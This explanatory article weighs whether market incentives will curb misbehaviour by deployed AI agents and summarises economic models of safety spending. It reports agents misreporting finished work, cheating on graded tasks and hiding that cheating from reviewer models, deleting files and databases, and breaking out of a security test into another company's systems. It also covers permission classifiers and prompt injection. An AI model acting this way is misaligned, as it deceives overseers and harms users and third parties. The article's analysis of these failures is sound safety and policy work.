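# Market incentives to reduce misbehaviour in deployed AI agents, and the risk users tolerate

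## What misbehaviour by AI agents is and who bears its cost

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending requests to other computers, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its products, adopts nearly the same one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a programming agent called Claude Code, and OpenAI sells a competing agent, Codex. Companies buy such agents to write software, clear backlogs and do routine office work, sometimes leaving them unsupervised for hours. Some agents take actions nobody requested or misreport what they did.

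*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes an example. A user gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report to support this. The user looked more closely and found that it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, since Fortune heard it from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who was describing an unnamed user's experience. A single anecdote also doesn't show how often this happens.

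Misbehaviour is an action or report by an agent that its user did not ask for and would object to if fully informed. An honest failed attempt does not count. If the agent had read all 80 files and missed half of the faults, or stopped after 11 and said so, the user would only have received poor work. The false report made it misbehaviour. It was also hidden misbehaviour, which users can notice only through a check they usually skip. A user who rereads 80 files to confirm that the agent read them saves very little time.

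Visible misbehaviour is the kind that the user notices soon and with little effort. Fortune (2026) described a case in February: a user named Yue had tried an always-on agent for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox it lost her original instruction, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Noticing can take longer. Matt Shumer, an investor, said that an agent deleted almost all the files on his Mac and had worked alone for more than an hour before he stepped in, according to Nolan. Hidden misbehaviour takes more work to find. Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, went through nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions before she concluded that the tool had become "lazy", and few customers will do that.

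### Error, misuse and attack

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions by AI agents. In overeager behaviour, the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect and treats a shared resource as a disposable test copy. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. The fourth cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this last cause in practice.

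Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told Nolan that recent frontier models show "far higher rates of misalignment" than earlier ones. His disagreement with Anthropic is partly about the meaning of the word, because the article uses "misalignment" for any divergence from what designers or users intended, which includes overeager behaviour. The definition of misbehaviour given above avoids this dispute because it depends on what the user asked for and would accept, so applying it doesn't require knowing the model's internal goals.

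When a user misuses an agent to commit online fraud, the agent does what he asked, and his victims are the ones who object.

It can be hard to tell misbehaviour from a misunderstanding or an ordinary product fault. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a parallel version of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This could be a misreading of a vague request or an action far beyond it. It probably counts as misbehaviour if the test is whether an informed user would object, because deletion is hard to undo and the agent could have checked with a single question. Other cases look like ordinary product faults. Anthropic attributed the laziness that Laurenzo found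 to a range of programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

Prompt injection also blurs the line, because an outsider writes the instruction but the agent carries it out. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, distinguishes it from accidental damage and worries about it more. The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame and how to train a model, but less for stopping the harm, because the defence in all four of Anthropic's cases is to block the action.

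### Who pays and who can prevent it

The developer trains the model, the deployer runs the agent, and the user gives it tasks. Third parties have no part in the arrangement but can still be harmed by it. One party may hold several roles. For example, a freelance programmer who runs Claude Code on a laptop is both deployer and user.

In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) treats the use of AI agents as a principal-agent problem. This is the economic term for the difficulties that arise when one party, the principal, delegates work to another whose conduct it cannot fully observe. The costs include the damage when the delegate's behaviour departs from the principal's goals, and the expense of structuring and monitoring the work. They typically grow as the tasks become more complex and the delegate gets more discretion. Employers respond with bonuses, supervision and sanctions.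 Kolt doubts that this approach carries over to AI agents, because financial rewards may not change how an agent pursues a goal and it is unclear how anyone would penalise one. Any incentive to prevent misbehaviour therefore has to work on the people and companies around the agent, and it works best on those who bear the loss.

Bruno Lemos, a developer at the software company Unlayer, said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had wiped his production database, the live one that a service depends on. In such a case, the business that deployed the agent is harmed first, because it loses data and spends hours on repairs, and its customers are harmed too if the service stops. Several parties could have prevented the loss: the model's developer by training the model to be more careful, the deployer by keeping backups and withholding the passwords to live systems, and the user by choosing a stricter setting.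 The victim is also a paying customer who knows which product did the damage. Nolan reports that after Lemos, Shumer and others complained, OpenAI acknowledged the issues and said it was working to fix them.

A false report of completed work harms the user first because the work was not done, and again when somebody relies on it. Any faults in the 69 unopened files remained, and they may harm a colleague or a customer months later, when nobody connects the harm with the agent. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex would sometimes claim to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, in one instance a change to code that did not exist. The user can prevent the harm only by checking the work. The developer can address the cause, but it also has incentives not to. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that graders favoured long answers during training, which look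 thorough. Long answers are also expensive, so developers then train models to be brief, and a model pushed too far does less than the user asked. Bengio likewise blamed training that economises on computation. Neither man offered a measurement. If they are right, commercial pressure to cut computing costs produces some of the misbehaviour that demand for reliable agents is supposed to remove.

When an AI agent breaks into another company's system, the loss falls on someone who bought nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could guard its own systems but had no say over the models or the test. Such a loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, so neither buyer nor seller counts it. Externalities can also be small and local. In another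 entry from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name on a shared computing cluster. That job could have belonged to someone else.

Law can make those who cause an externality take its cost into account. Kolt argues for dividing liability among those who design, operate and use agents, and for rules that specify when each is liable. He also warns that a failure in one agent could spread quickly to other agents that rely on it, which would put still more of the loss on people with no connection to the original purchase.

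### Why buyers want longer unsupervised work

Agents are attractive because they work while their users do other things. In a post quoted by Fortune, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis described waking to find that his agent had done eight hours of work overnight. In OpenAI's account of using Codex agents to build a software product with about a million lines of code, the team called human time and attention its "one truly scarce resource". Diamandis and OpenAI are both promoting the technology, but the reasoning does not depend on their enthusiasm, because users can buy more computing time and run more agents at once but cannot add hours to their own day.

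Every interruption uses some of that fixed supply. A permission prompt is a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. If an agent stops at a prompt at eleven in the evening and its user wakes at seven, the agent does no work overnight, however trivial the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at OpenAI many of the actions that need approval are mundane network calls or simple scripts, and that the restrictions often make long background sessions impossible. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at the company, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval.

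Approval prompts also become less useful as they multiply, because people stop paying close attention to what they approve, an effect Anthropic calls approval fatigue. A user who clicks through a hundred requests may get little protection for the effort. Longer tasks have more steps to approve, so the tasks on which an agent would save the most time are also the hardest to supervise action by action.

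*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same tension with two cost curves. The cost of automating a task, c_A, falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of human verification, c_H, rises with the delay before results can be judged and with the wages of the scarce experts who can judge them. For some tasks, checking becomes uneconomic even where it is technically possible. The model predicts that firms will deploy anyway, without verification, and that hidden risk will accumulate. Whether firms behave this way is an empirical question.

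### Time horizon and run time

The press reports two measures of "how long an agent can work", and people often confuse them. One is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve p(t), the predicted probability that the agent succeeds on a task that a human completes in time t. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5.

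Run time is how long an agent works before it stops or somebody stops it. In Claude Code, Anthropic measures it from the start of the agent's turn until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

An agent's measured time horizon can be much longer than its turns in actual use. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR (2026) gave a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In Anthropic's records from around the same time, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand exceeded roughly 42 minutes. These figures are compatible because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person five hours can take an agent far less time. METR's tests also run without human interaction or real-world consequences,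 whereas real users interrupt and Claude stops to ask questions.

The 80-files case shows why the distinction matters. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split the work. If each file could be reviewed independently, the user had set something closer to one short task repeated 80 times. The run might be long, but the work was only modestly difficult, and a longer time horizon would not by itself have made the agent open the other 69 files. A time horizon also does not indicate whether the agent admits failure or claims success at the end of an unsuccessful run.

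### Permission settings

An agent's permission settings let users control how much it may do without approval. Anthropic and OpenAI document a similar range of settings for their programming agents, from asking before most consequential actions to almost never asking. OpenAI's agent, Codex, relies more than Anthropic's on a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach.

| Who checks an action | Claude Code | Codex |
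|---|---|---|
| The user, beforehand | Manual mode: prompts before most file edits, commands and network access | Default: works freely inside the sandbox and prompts before going outside it |
| The user, afterwards for edits | acceptEdits mode: edits and deletes files in the working folder without a prompt | No direct counterpart, though users can write rules that exempt certain commands |
| A second AI model | Auto mode: a classifier approves or blocks actions | Auto-review: a separate agent approves or denies requests to leave the sandbox |
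| Nobody, with few exceptions | Bypass mode: skips permission prompts, even for writes to protected locations | Full access: no sandbox and no prompts |

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent researches and proposes changes but does not edit the user's source code until the user approves the plan.

The automated check is the newest of these arrangements and directly addresses the shortage of attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents it as a balance between users' desire not to be interrupted and the need to avoid harmful actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the user gets the prompts back. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which saves more attention but removes a chance to discover a misunderstanding.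 Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety. A check on individual actions also might not have caught the false report about the 80 files, because the problem was actions the agent never took.

Settings are useful evidence because they show what people do with a real agent and real files at stake. The evidence is imperfect, since many users keep the developer's default mode, and someone who turns prompts off may have thought hard about the risk or not at all. It remains unclear whether the commercial pressure to remove misbehaviour keeps pace with the demand for agents that work longer alone, and how much risk users and firms accept in the meantime, judging by what they say and by the settings and deployments they choose.

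## Arguments that markets will correct misbehaviour, and the objections

Some people expect commercial pressure to remove most misbehaviour without outside help, because few customers will pay for an agent that ignores its instructions. In *Eli's shortform feed*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Tyre predicted that AI agents would be very obedient. They would pursue a goal for as long as a task required it, but would have no persistent goals of their own. He wrote this when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were current models, and a reader objected that he was relying too much on present systems, which still needed constant supervision. Tyre replied that he based his prediction on commercial incentives, not on how current agents behave. Future agents would be obedient because disobedience badly hurts their commercial value, so market pressures would "either solve the problem or try very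 hard and legibly fail". He said the forecast reflected what felt realistic to him at the time, and he expected his impressions to change within a month.

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

- A disobedient agent is worth much less to the people who pay for it.
- Those people notice the disobedience soon enough for it to affect what they buy.
- Developers respond to the lost sales by working hard on the fault, and they change the agent's behaviour and not just how its work looks.
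- If the effort fails, outsiders can see that it failed.
- Therefore agents will become obedient, or everyone will know that they have not.

Tyre explicitly claimed only that disobedience reduces sales and that developers will respond. The conclusion also depends on premises about noticing, which he left mostly implicit.

Examples of agents misbehaving today do not refute this argument. Customers reported deleted files and databases to OpenAI, which fits the argument because the damage was obvious and the complaints drew a response. A fault that persisted while buyers believed it was gone would count against the argument.

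People who argue that markets will correct misbehaviour often make two related claims. The first is that alignment, meaning that a system does what its developer or user intends, helps a company win customers. A business will hesitate to deploy an agent with even a 1% chance of a severe failure, and many companies are struggling to make AI products reliable, so whoever succeeds stands to earn a lot. The second is that people buy AI services to pursue their own goals, so few would subscribe to a chatbot that spent its computing time on whatever was best for humanity. Sceptics answer that customers tolerate a good deal of opacity when a product is useful, and cite social media recommendation algorithms as an example.

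The other claim is that current models already follow developer intent well. Its proponents say that it is hard to make a model dishonest by prompting alone, and that models have become better at following intent as developers trained them harder. They also cite a test in which a model working for a simulated trading firm made an illegal insider trade and hid it, but stopped once its instructions ruled this out. They think the model had misjudged what its employer wanted. Users disagree about how honest the models are in practice. One said that every day models invented quotations and disguised unfinished work. Another rarely encountered lies, and attributed this partly to asking only questions that a model could answer truthfully. People may therefore form opposite impressions of the same models because they give them different work.

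### Faults that customers miss

The reader who challenged Tyre disputed the assumption that customers notice disobedience. This reader argued that disobedience lowers an agent's market value only if someone detects it and it soon costs the user money. In the case of the 80 files, a user who had not looked closely would have counted as a satisfied customer and might have recommended the product.

Delay also weakens market pressure, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time a customer discovers the fault. Competition between developers does not solve this, because customers can reward the more honest product only if they can tell which one it is. Otherwise they will choose by price, speed and how good the results look, and a developer that spends money on honest reporting will earn little from it.

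But much work that is hard to check today becomes easier to check later. A strategic memo is difficult to judge on the day an agent writes it, but six months later its predictions can be compared with what happened. Developers already receive some of this evidence through complaints and follow-up requests, and they could collect more by having agents ask users a few weeks later what worked. They would still have to trace each result to the agent's work, which is easier for a failed prediction than for a bad decision that several people made together.

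### Greenblatt's account of hidden faults

Ryan Greenblatt describes such faults in detail in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He drew mostly on his own work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and partly on other users' reports. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and often stopped early and claimed to have finished.

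In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which lets a program work on one thing while it waits for another, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no interruption points and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed. The agent reported this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, the script printed errors, and the agent told Greenblatt that the task was done. He found out that it was not when he tried to use the machines.

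Greenblatt also saw reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task. In one case, several agents were working in parallel on a problem with a numerical score, and one of them cheated blatantly. Greenblatt asked another copy of the model to merge the approaches and describe how they differed. The copy did not mention the cheating, so he wasted time tuning a combined approach that included it. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it immediately. On some kinds of task he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he was unsure how widely that rate applies. He less often saw agents delete files or use passwords they should have left alone.

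Greenblatt said that he had not seen Anthropic's models tell direct, obviously intentional lies. When he asked an agent whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. A user who thinks to ask can therefore find some of these faults easily. They are harder to catch when no human is present. When Greenblatt had another copy of the model review the work, the working agent often gave the reviewer excuses, such as time limits that did not exist. He also required the agent to state that it had gone through a whole checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes said so when it had not.

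The problems occurred mostly in large, difficult tasks, especially those that differed from ordinary software engineering or that a program could not easily check. Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's report that he pushes the models close to their limits and often runs agents unsupervised in an orchestrator, a program in which a planning agent hands out work to others. He expects someone who works closely with an agent on typical software tasks to see much less of this behaviour. His account therefore can't be used to estimate what the average customer experiences, but it is more informative about the long, unsupervised work that developers hope to sell next.

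Readers disagreed about how bad this was. An employee of an AI company thought the report left out the good news, and argued that current models do not scheme against their training or oversight, or strategically cover up mistakes. Greenblatt agreed that models usually admit mistakes when asked, but was less certain that they do not strategically cover them up. Another reader compared the models to employees in large organisations, who also hide mistakes because looking competent helps them get promoted, and suggested that the habit might be easier to correct in an AI. Others had seen the same faults. One Claude Code user reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed that the test had already been failing. People who comment on such a post are not a random sample of users, so their replies are weak evidence of how common the faults are.

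### Training on the appearance of success

Greenblatt's explanation is a reason to doubt the premise that developers who work on a fault will change the behaviour itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, grades the attempts, and adjusts the model to make highly graded behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model. If it cannot tell finished work from work that only looks finished, both get the same grade, and work that only looks finished usually takes less effort.

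A simplified calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose an honest attempt earns a good grade with probability s, and the grader detects a fake with probability d. A fake earns a good grade with probability 1 − d, so training favours faking when 1 − d > s. On a routine programming task with thorough tests, s might be 0.9 and d might be 0.8, so honest work does better, by 0.9 to 0.2. On a research project that the model can rarely complete, s might be 0.3 and d 0.5, so faking does better, by 0.5 to 0.3. These numbers are invented and the calculation ignores partial credit, but its pattern matches Greenblatt's experience, in which the trouble appeared when tasks were both hard to do and hard to check. A more capable model will succeed more often on a given task, but it may also produce more convincing fakes, and its developer will give it harder tasks.

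Redwood Research's report calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking". Greenblatt suspects it is a collection of learned habits that happened to earn good grades. He does not think the models hold a coherent hidden goal or intend sabotage. As evidence, he notes that the parts his agents skipped were typically harder to do or harder for a program to check. He calls much of this speculation, and he is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if developers fixed the grading in their current training tasks.

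If he is right, commercial effort can make hidden faults worse. Training on customer ratings, for example, rewards a model only for what customers can see. Developers might instead train on real projects and wait for the results. This would address several of Greenblatt's complaints, but he worries that it could also give a model goals about whether anyone ever discovers a shortcut, over longer and longer periods.

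### Profitable products with deeper faults

Tyre's conclusion also depends on people being able to see when a developer has failed to fix disobedience. Critics of the wider argument reply that a company needs a product that does not alarm its customers or regulators, and a product can meet that standard while still giving them reason for alarm. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to stop making threats. Complaints stop and sales recover, but nobody knows whether the improvement would hold in a more capable model or in unfamiliar situations, and no customer is paying the developer to find out.

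Optimists respond that making highly reliable products is already a large part of solving alignment, because such products can do a great deal of valuable work at low risk. Critics worry about a system that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave, so that its good record would be no reassurance. On this point, the two sides disagree mainly about whether such systems will exist. Neither Anthropic nor Greenblatt claims to have found one in practice.

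The two sides disagree less about current agents than they seem to. Greenblatt expects the faults that are easiest to notice and measure to improve reasonably quickly. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or would at least stop being one of the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. These forecasts are for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. But he thinks similar faults will very likely persist in work where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

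How developers achieve the improvement also matters. If they collect higher-quality grades for easily verified tasks in their own research, agents could become dependable there but remain sloppy elsewhere. If they find general methods that make a model try properly at everything, Greenblatt thinks this would mostly or fully solve the problem unless the models were scheming. As long as customers buy agents mainly for work that is easy to check, they could be equally satisfied either way.

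Outsiders also depend partly on developers to report failures. With each major release, Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much more misaligned in use than he would have expected from their cards. Redwood Research's report attributes part of the gap to his unusual use, and part to Anthropic's reliance on its own metrics and internal experience. He thought commercial incentives to understate problems might explain some of the rest. Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best aligned by a significant margin on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt, who assessed this model only from public documents, noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to. An optimist could fairly reply that anyone could learn of this failure from the public documents.

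### Harm that the buyer does not pay for

Sometimes misbehaviour raises an agent's value to its user, contrary to the argument's starting premise. The reader in Tyre's thread imagined an agent that, without being asked, works out how to evade a bank's fraud detection. The user sees only that payments go through smoothly, and is pleased. Whether this counts as misbehaviour depends on how the user would react to the full story. A user who learned that they had been committing fraud, and might be prosecuted, would probably object. Another might be delighted, in which case the agent has served its buyer well at the bank's expense. Neither user has a reason to complain until somebody finds out. Flattery raises a milder version of this problem, since an agent that praises a weak business plan may sell better than one that points out the plan's flaws.

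The argument that markets will correct misbehaviour is weaker when the harm falls on third parties, even if everyone can see it. Hugging Face had not bought the agents that attacked it in the break-in of July 2026, so it had no contract it could refuse to renew. A buyer who insists on an obedient agent may not object to one that overloads another company's servers to finish a job sooner. Economists call such harm an externality and count it as a market failure, because developers spend less on preventing it than they would if they had to pay for it.

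Some optimists expect governments, journalists and industry standards, as well as customers, to make it nearly impossible to release a powerful model that is clearly misaligned. They may be right, but by relying on these other pressures they concede that sales alone are not enough. Liability rules like those Kolt proposes would add to the pressure only where the victim can find out what happened and who was responsible.

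### Longer tasks and the demand for checking

The optimists' best reply to the problem of hidden faults is that these faults become more expensive as agents take on longer tasks, so buyers will pay to find them. A check is worthwhile when q × r × L > c, where q is the probability of a hidden fault, r is the share of faults the check catches, L is the loss avoided by catching a fault, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose an agent's work has a hidden fault 10% of the time, and a check catches 80% of these faults. If the agent replaces five minutes of work by someone who costs $100 an hour, a fault wastes about $8 and the check is worth up to 67 cents. If the agent replaces a 40-hour week, a fault wastes $4,000 and the check is worth up to $320.

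That may not be enough. An expert who needs a full day to review the week's work costs $800. The buyer would still skip the review unless a fault would cause at least $10,000 of damage, for example because other people had built on the faulty work. The reply therefore holds only if losses grow faster than the cost of checking. Losses probably do grow quickly when one piece of work depends on another, but the cost of checking could too, since longer projects contain more decisions that only an expert can judge.

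AI reviewers could reduce this burden, and Greenblatt's experience offers some support for using them. A separate copy of the model usually gave a mostly accurate review. The checks and instructions he designed for his own work resolved roughly 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another, but they slowed the work and required his judgement to set up. Reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up, even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. They also seemed less reliable when the agents had already been using regular reviews to guide their work, presumably because the agents had come to satisfy the reviewer more than the user.

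Some firms are already paying for this kind of work. One reader who replied to Greenblatt runs a company that sells AI security scanning, and said that much of its work is setting up the right environment for each task. Without that setup, the model tended to report trivial security problems when it could find no real ones. AI developers also have a reason to reduce misbehaviour, because they use agents for their own research and a false report of success misleads them as much as any customer. Redwood Research accepts in its report that developers will have to solve many of these problems before they can fully automate that research. Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives "might help a bunch" without solving the problem.

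Buyers have this reason to pay for checks only when they would bear the loss themselves. The table shows what each side expects, depending on who is harmed and whether the user soon notices.

| | Harms the buyer | Harms others |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible to the user** | Both sides expect strong pressure. A customer whose database disappears complains, and the developer has a reason to fix the fault. | Optimists expect pressure from publicity, regulators and industry standards. Sceptics expect it only where these impose a real cost on the buyer or developer. |
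| **Hidden from the user** | Optimists expect pressure to grow with the length of tasks, as buyers pay for checks. Sceptics expect developers to improve the appearance of the work faster than the work itself. | Optimists have to rely on outside investigators and the law. Sceptics expect almost no pressure, and expect demand for the misbehaviour where the user profits from it. |

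## Economic models of safety spending and misbehaving agents

Two working papers from 2026 use economic models to work out how far commercial incentives would reduce misbehaviour. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much a developer and its business customers would spend on making a model safer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines what happens when agents use some of a firm's computing capacity for an unauthorised task. Neither paper tests its predictions on company data, so the results show only what would follow if firms and agents behaved as the models assume.

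### Tsoy's model of safety spending

In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money, but now and then it causes an accident, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice to a customer who wants to cancel a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can make accidents rarer by collecting safety data, meaning examples for training the model to behave better. They move in this order:

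1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until everything sells.

Economists solve such a game backwards from the last step, because each party anticipates the later steps. In the bargaining step, the developer and a deployer divide the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power. If access is worth $1,000 to a travel agency after subtracting the cost of running the AI model, and the two have equal power, each gets $500. In the main version of the economic model, the developer pays nothing when an accident happens. It invests in safety only because a safer AI model is worth more to deployers, who then agree to a higher fee.

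A deployer's cost of producing one unit is c = a + b/n^β, where a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, n is the effective amount of safety data, b is the extra accident cost when n is 1, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. Tsoy took this shape from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training data grows. The table uses invented values, b = $10 and β = 0.5.

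| Safety data points | Accident cost per unit | Saving per unit from each added data point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | |
| 400 | $0.50 | 0.17 cents |
| 1,600 | $0.25 | 0.02 cents |
| 6,400 | $0.125 | 0.003 cents |

Halving the accident cost always takes four times as much data, so each added point saves less than the one before. Suppose a data point costs $10 and the deployer's profit falls by $16,000 for every dollar added to its unit cost. At 400 points, one more would cut the unit cost by about 0.06 cents. That is worth about $10, the price of the point, so the deployer stops there. Accidents still cost it 50 cents per unit. In general, it stops at n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where A is the profit lost per dollar of unit cost and λ is the price of a data point. So the market leaves a tolerable rate of accidents even when buyers notice and pay for every one.

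### Why the developer spends too little

The developer's data helps every deployer at once, but it fits each deployer's work less well than data that deployer collects itself. Suppose there are 100 deployers like the one above, they pay by subscription, and the developer has half the bargaining power. Suppose also that the developer's data is equivalent to only its square root in tailored data, so 2,500 general data points are as useful as 50 tailored ones. Once the developer has 625 points, one more costs it $10 and saves the deployers $20 in total, because each needs slightly less data of its own. The developer can recover only half of that saving through fees, so it stops at 625, although the industry as a whole would gain if the developer continued to 2,500.

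The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for the extra data, but each negotiates separately, after the developer has already invested, so they do not pay for it. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem that a subsidy to the developer might help solve.

In this example, the developer's low spending does not make the final product less safe, because deployers add enough data to reach the equivalent of 400 tailored points in either case. The only effect is that the industry pays about $6,000 more than it needs to, out of roughly $380,000. The result is worse when deployers add no data of their own, such as when a freelance programmer runs Claude Code without retraining the model. With the same values for β and the usefulness of general data, a developer that captures half of the saving instead of all of it would collect 43% less data, and accident costs would be about 15%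 higher. This calculation excludes the effects of competition between deployers.

The way the developer charges also affects how much it invests in safety. A fee per token (a short piece of text that a language model processes) raises the cost of each unit of a deployer's output, so deployers produce less and use the model less. Tsoy finds that the developer earns more and invests more in safety when it charges a subscription instead.

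### Competition between deployers

Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents, for example, has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, even though they have only moved from one firm to another within the industry.

For ten firms whose products score 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a change in one firm's costs affects its own profit four times as much as it affects the industry's combined profit. With β = 0.5, each firm then wants about two and a half times as much safety data as a cartel would choose for it.

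This supports the view that competition rewards reliable products, but only relative to the level of safety that is most profitable for the industry, which may be well below what the public would want. Competition also discourages investment, because each additional rival reduces every firm's profits. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes profits and the benefit consumers get from the products, but not direct harm to consumers from accidents. In an extension that includes this harm, the best level of safety spending is not always higher, because safer products are cheaper to make, so people buy more of them, and greater use can bring more accidents.

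### Standards, fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for deployers has no effect if they would have met it anyway. A stricter standard makes them collect more data, and the developer does not cut its own spending in response. If regulators instead set a minimum for the developer, deployers add less data themselves, but total safety does not fall. Either rule, if too strict, can make the AI model unprofitable, in which case deployers stop using it or the developer leaves the market.

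Fines make accidents more expensive. In the example of the deployer with 400 data points, doubling the cost of every accident would lead it to collect about 635, which would reduce accidents by about a fifth. Halving the price of data with a subsidy would have the same effect on safety. A fine lowers profits while a subsidy raises them, but someone has to fund the subsidy. If deployers are already adding their own data, a small subsidy to the developer mostly changes who collects the data.

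Tsoy also finds that moving part of the existing liability for accidents from deployers to the developer has no effect on safety, because the developer passes the cost on through higher fees. Adding new liability has two opposing effects, since it makes safety data more valuable but leaves everyone with less profit to invest.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a weak safety standard for the deployer alone can make the final product less safe.

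A small example based on their formulas shows how. Suppose that the two companies share revenue equally, that each unit of safety in the final product earns each of them $1, and that adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 units, so the product has a safety level of 1.0. The developer earns $1.00 and spends $0.25, keeping $0.75. Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to bring the product's safety to at least 0.8. If the developer adds nothing, the deployer will supply all 0.8 units, because it still makes $0.16. The developer then keeps $0.80 instead of $0.75, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Without the rule, a developer that stopped investing would have kept only $0.50, because the deployer would have added only 0.5 units.

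In this example, requiring the developer to add 0.5 units as well brings safety back to 1.0. The example holds the division of revenue fixed, whereas in the full game the companies can negotiate it after the regulator announces the rules. Laufer and colleagues give their own numerical example with three deployers, where a standard of 1.2 for the deployers alone lowers safety in two of the three products. Adding a standard of 0.8 for the developer removes this effect. They also find that well-chosen standards for both sides can leave both better off, because each company can rely on the other to contribute to safety.

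Tsoy finds that weak regulation does not backfire, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified quadratic costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to divide revenue before the developer invests, so once a rule guarantees the final level of safety, the developer earns nothing by contributing to it. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer invests, so the developer can charge customers for saving them compliance costs. Whether weak regulation backfires may therefore depend on whether developers can charge more for a safer model.

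### Accidents that deployers do not notice

Tsoy assumes that deployers bear a cost for accidents and know how that cost falls as they add safety data. These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that insults a customer, but less so for an agent that falsely reports having read 80 files.

Under the cost function, if the deployer in the example notices and pays for only one accident in five, b is effectively $2 instead of $10. The deployer then stops at about 137 data points instead of 400, and the true accident rate is about 71% higher. The deployer would still think it had chosen sensibly, because the accidents it knows about would cost it only about 17 cents per unit. If the training data also came from the accidents that deployers notice, as the objections to market correction suggest it might, the remaining safety spending would go mostly toward preventing noticeable accidents.

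Harm to outsiders is similarly left out of the calculation unless the deployer pays for it through a fine, a lawsuit or damage to its reputation. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. An agent that breaks into another company's systems may not fit this pattern. The model also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that adopting AI does not let one firm drive its competitors out of business.

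### Pinter's model of a misbehaving agent

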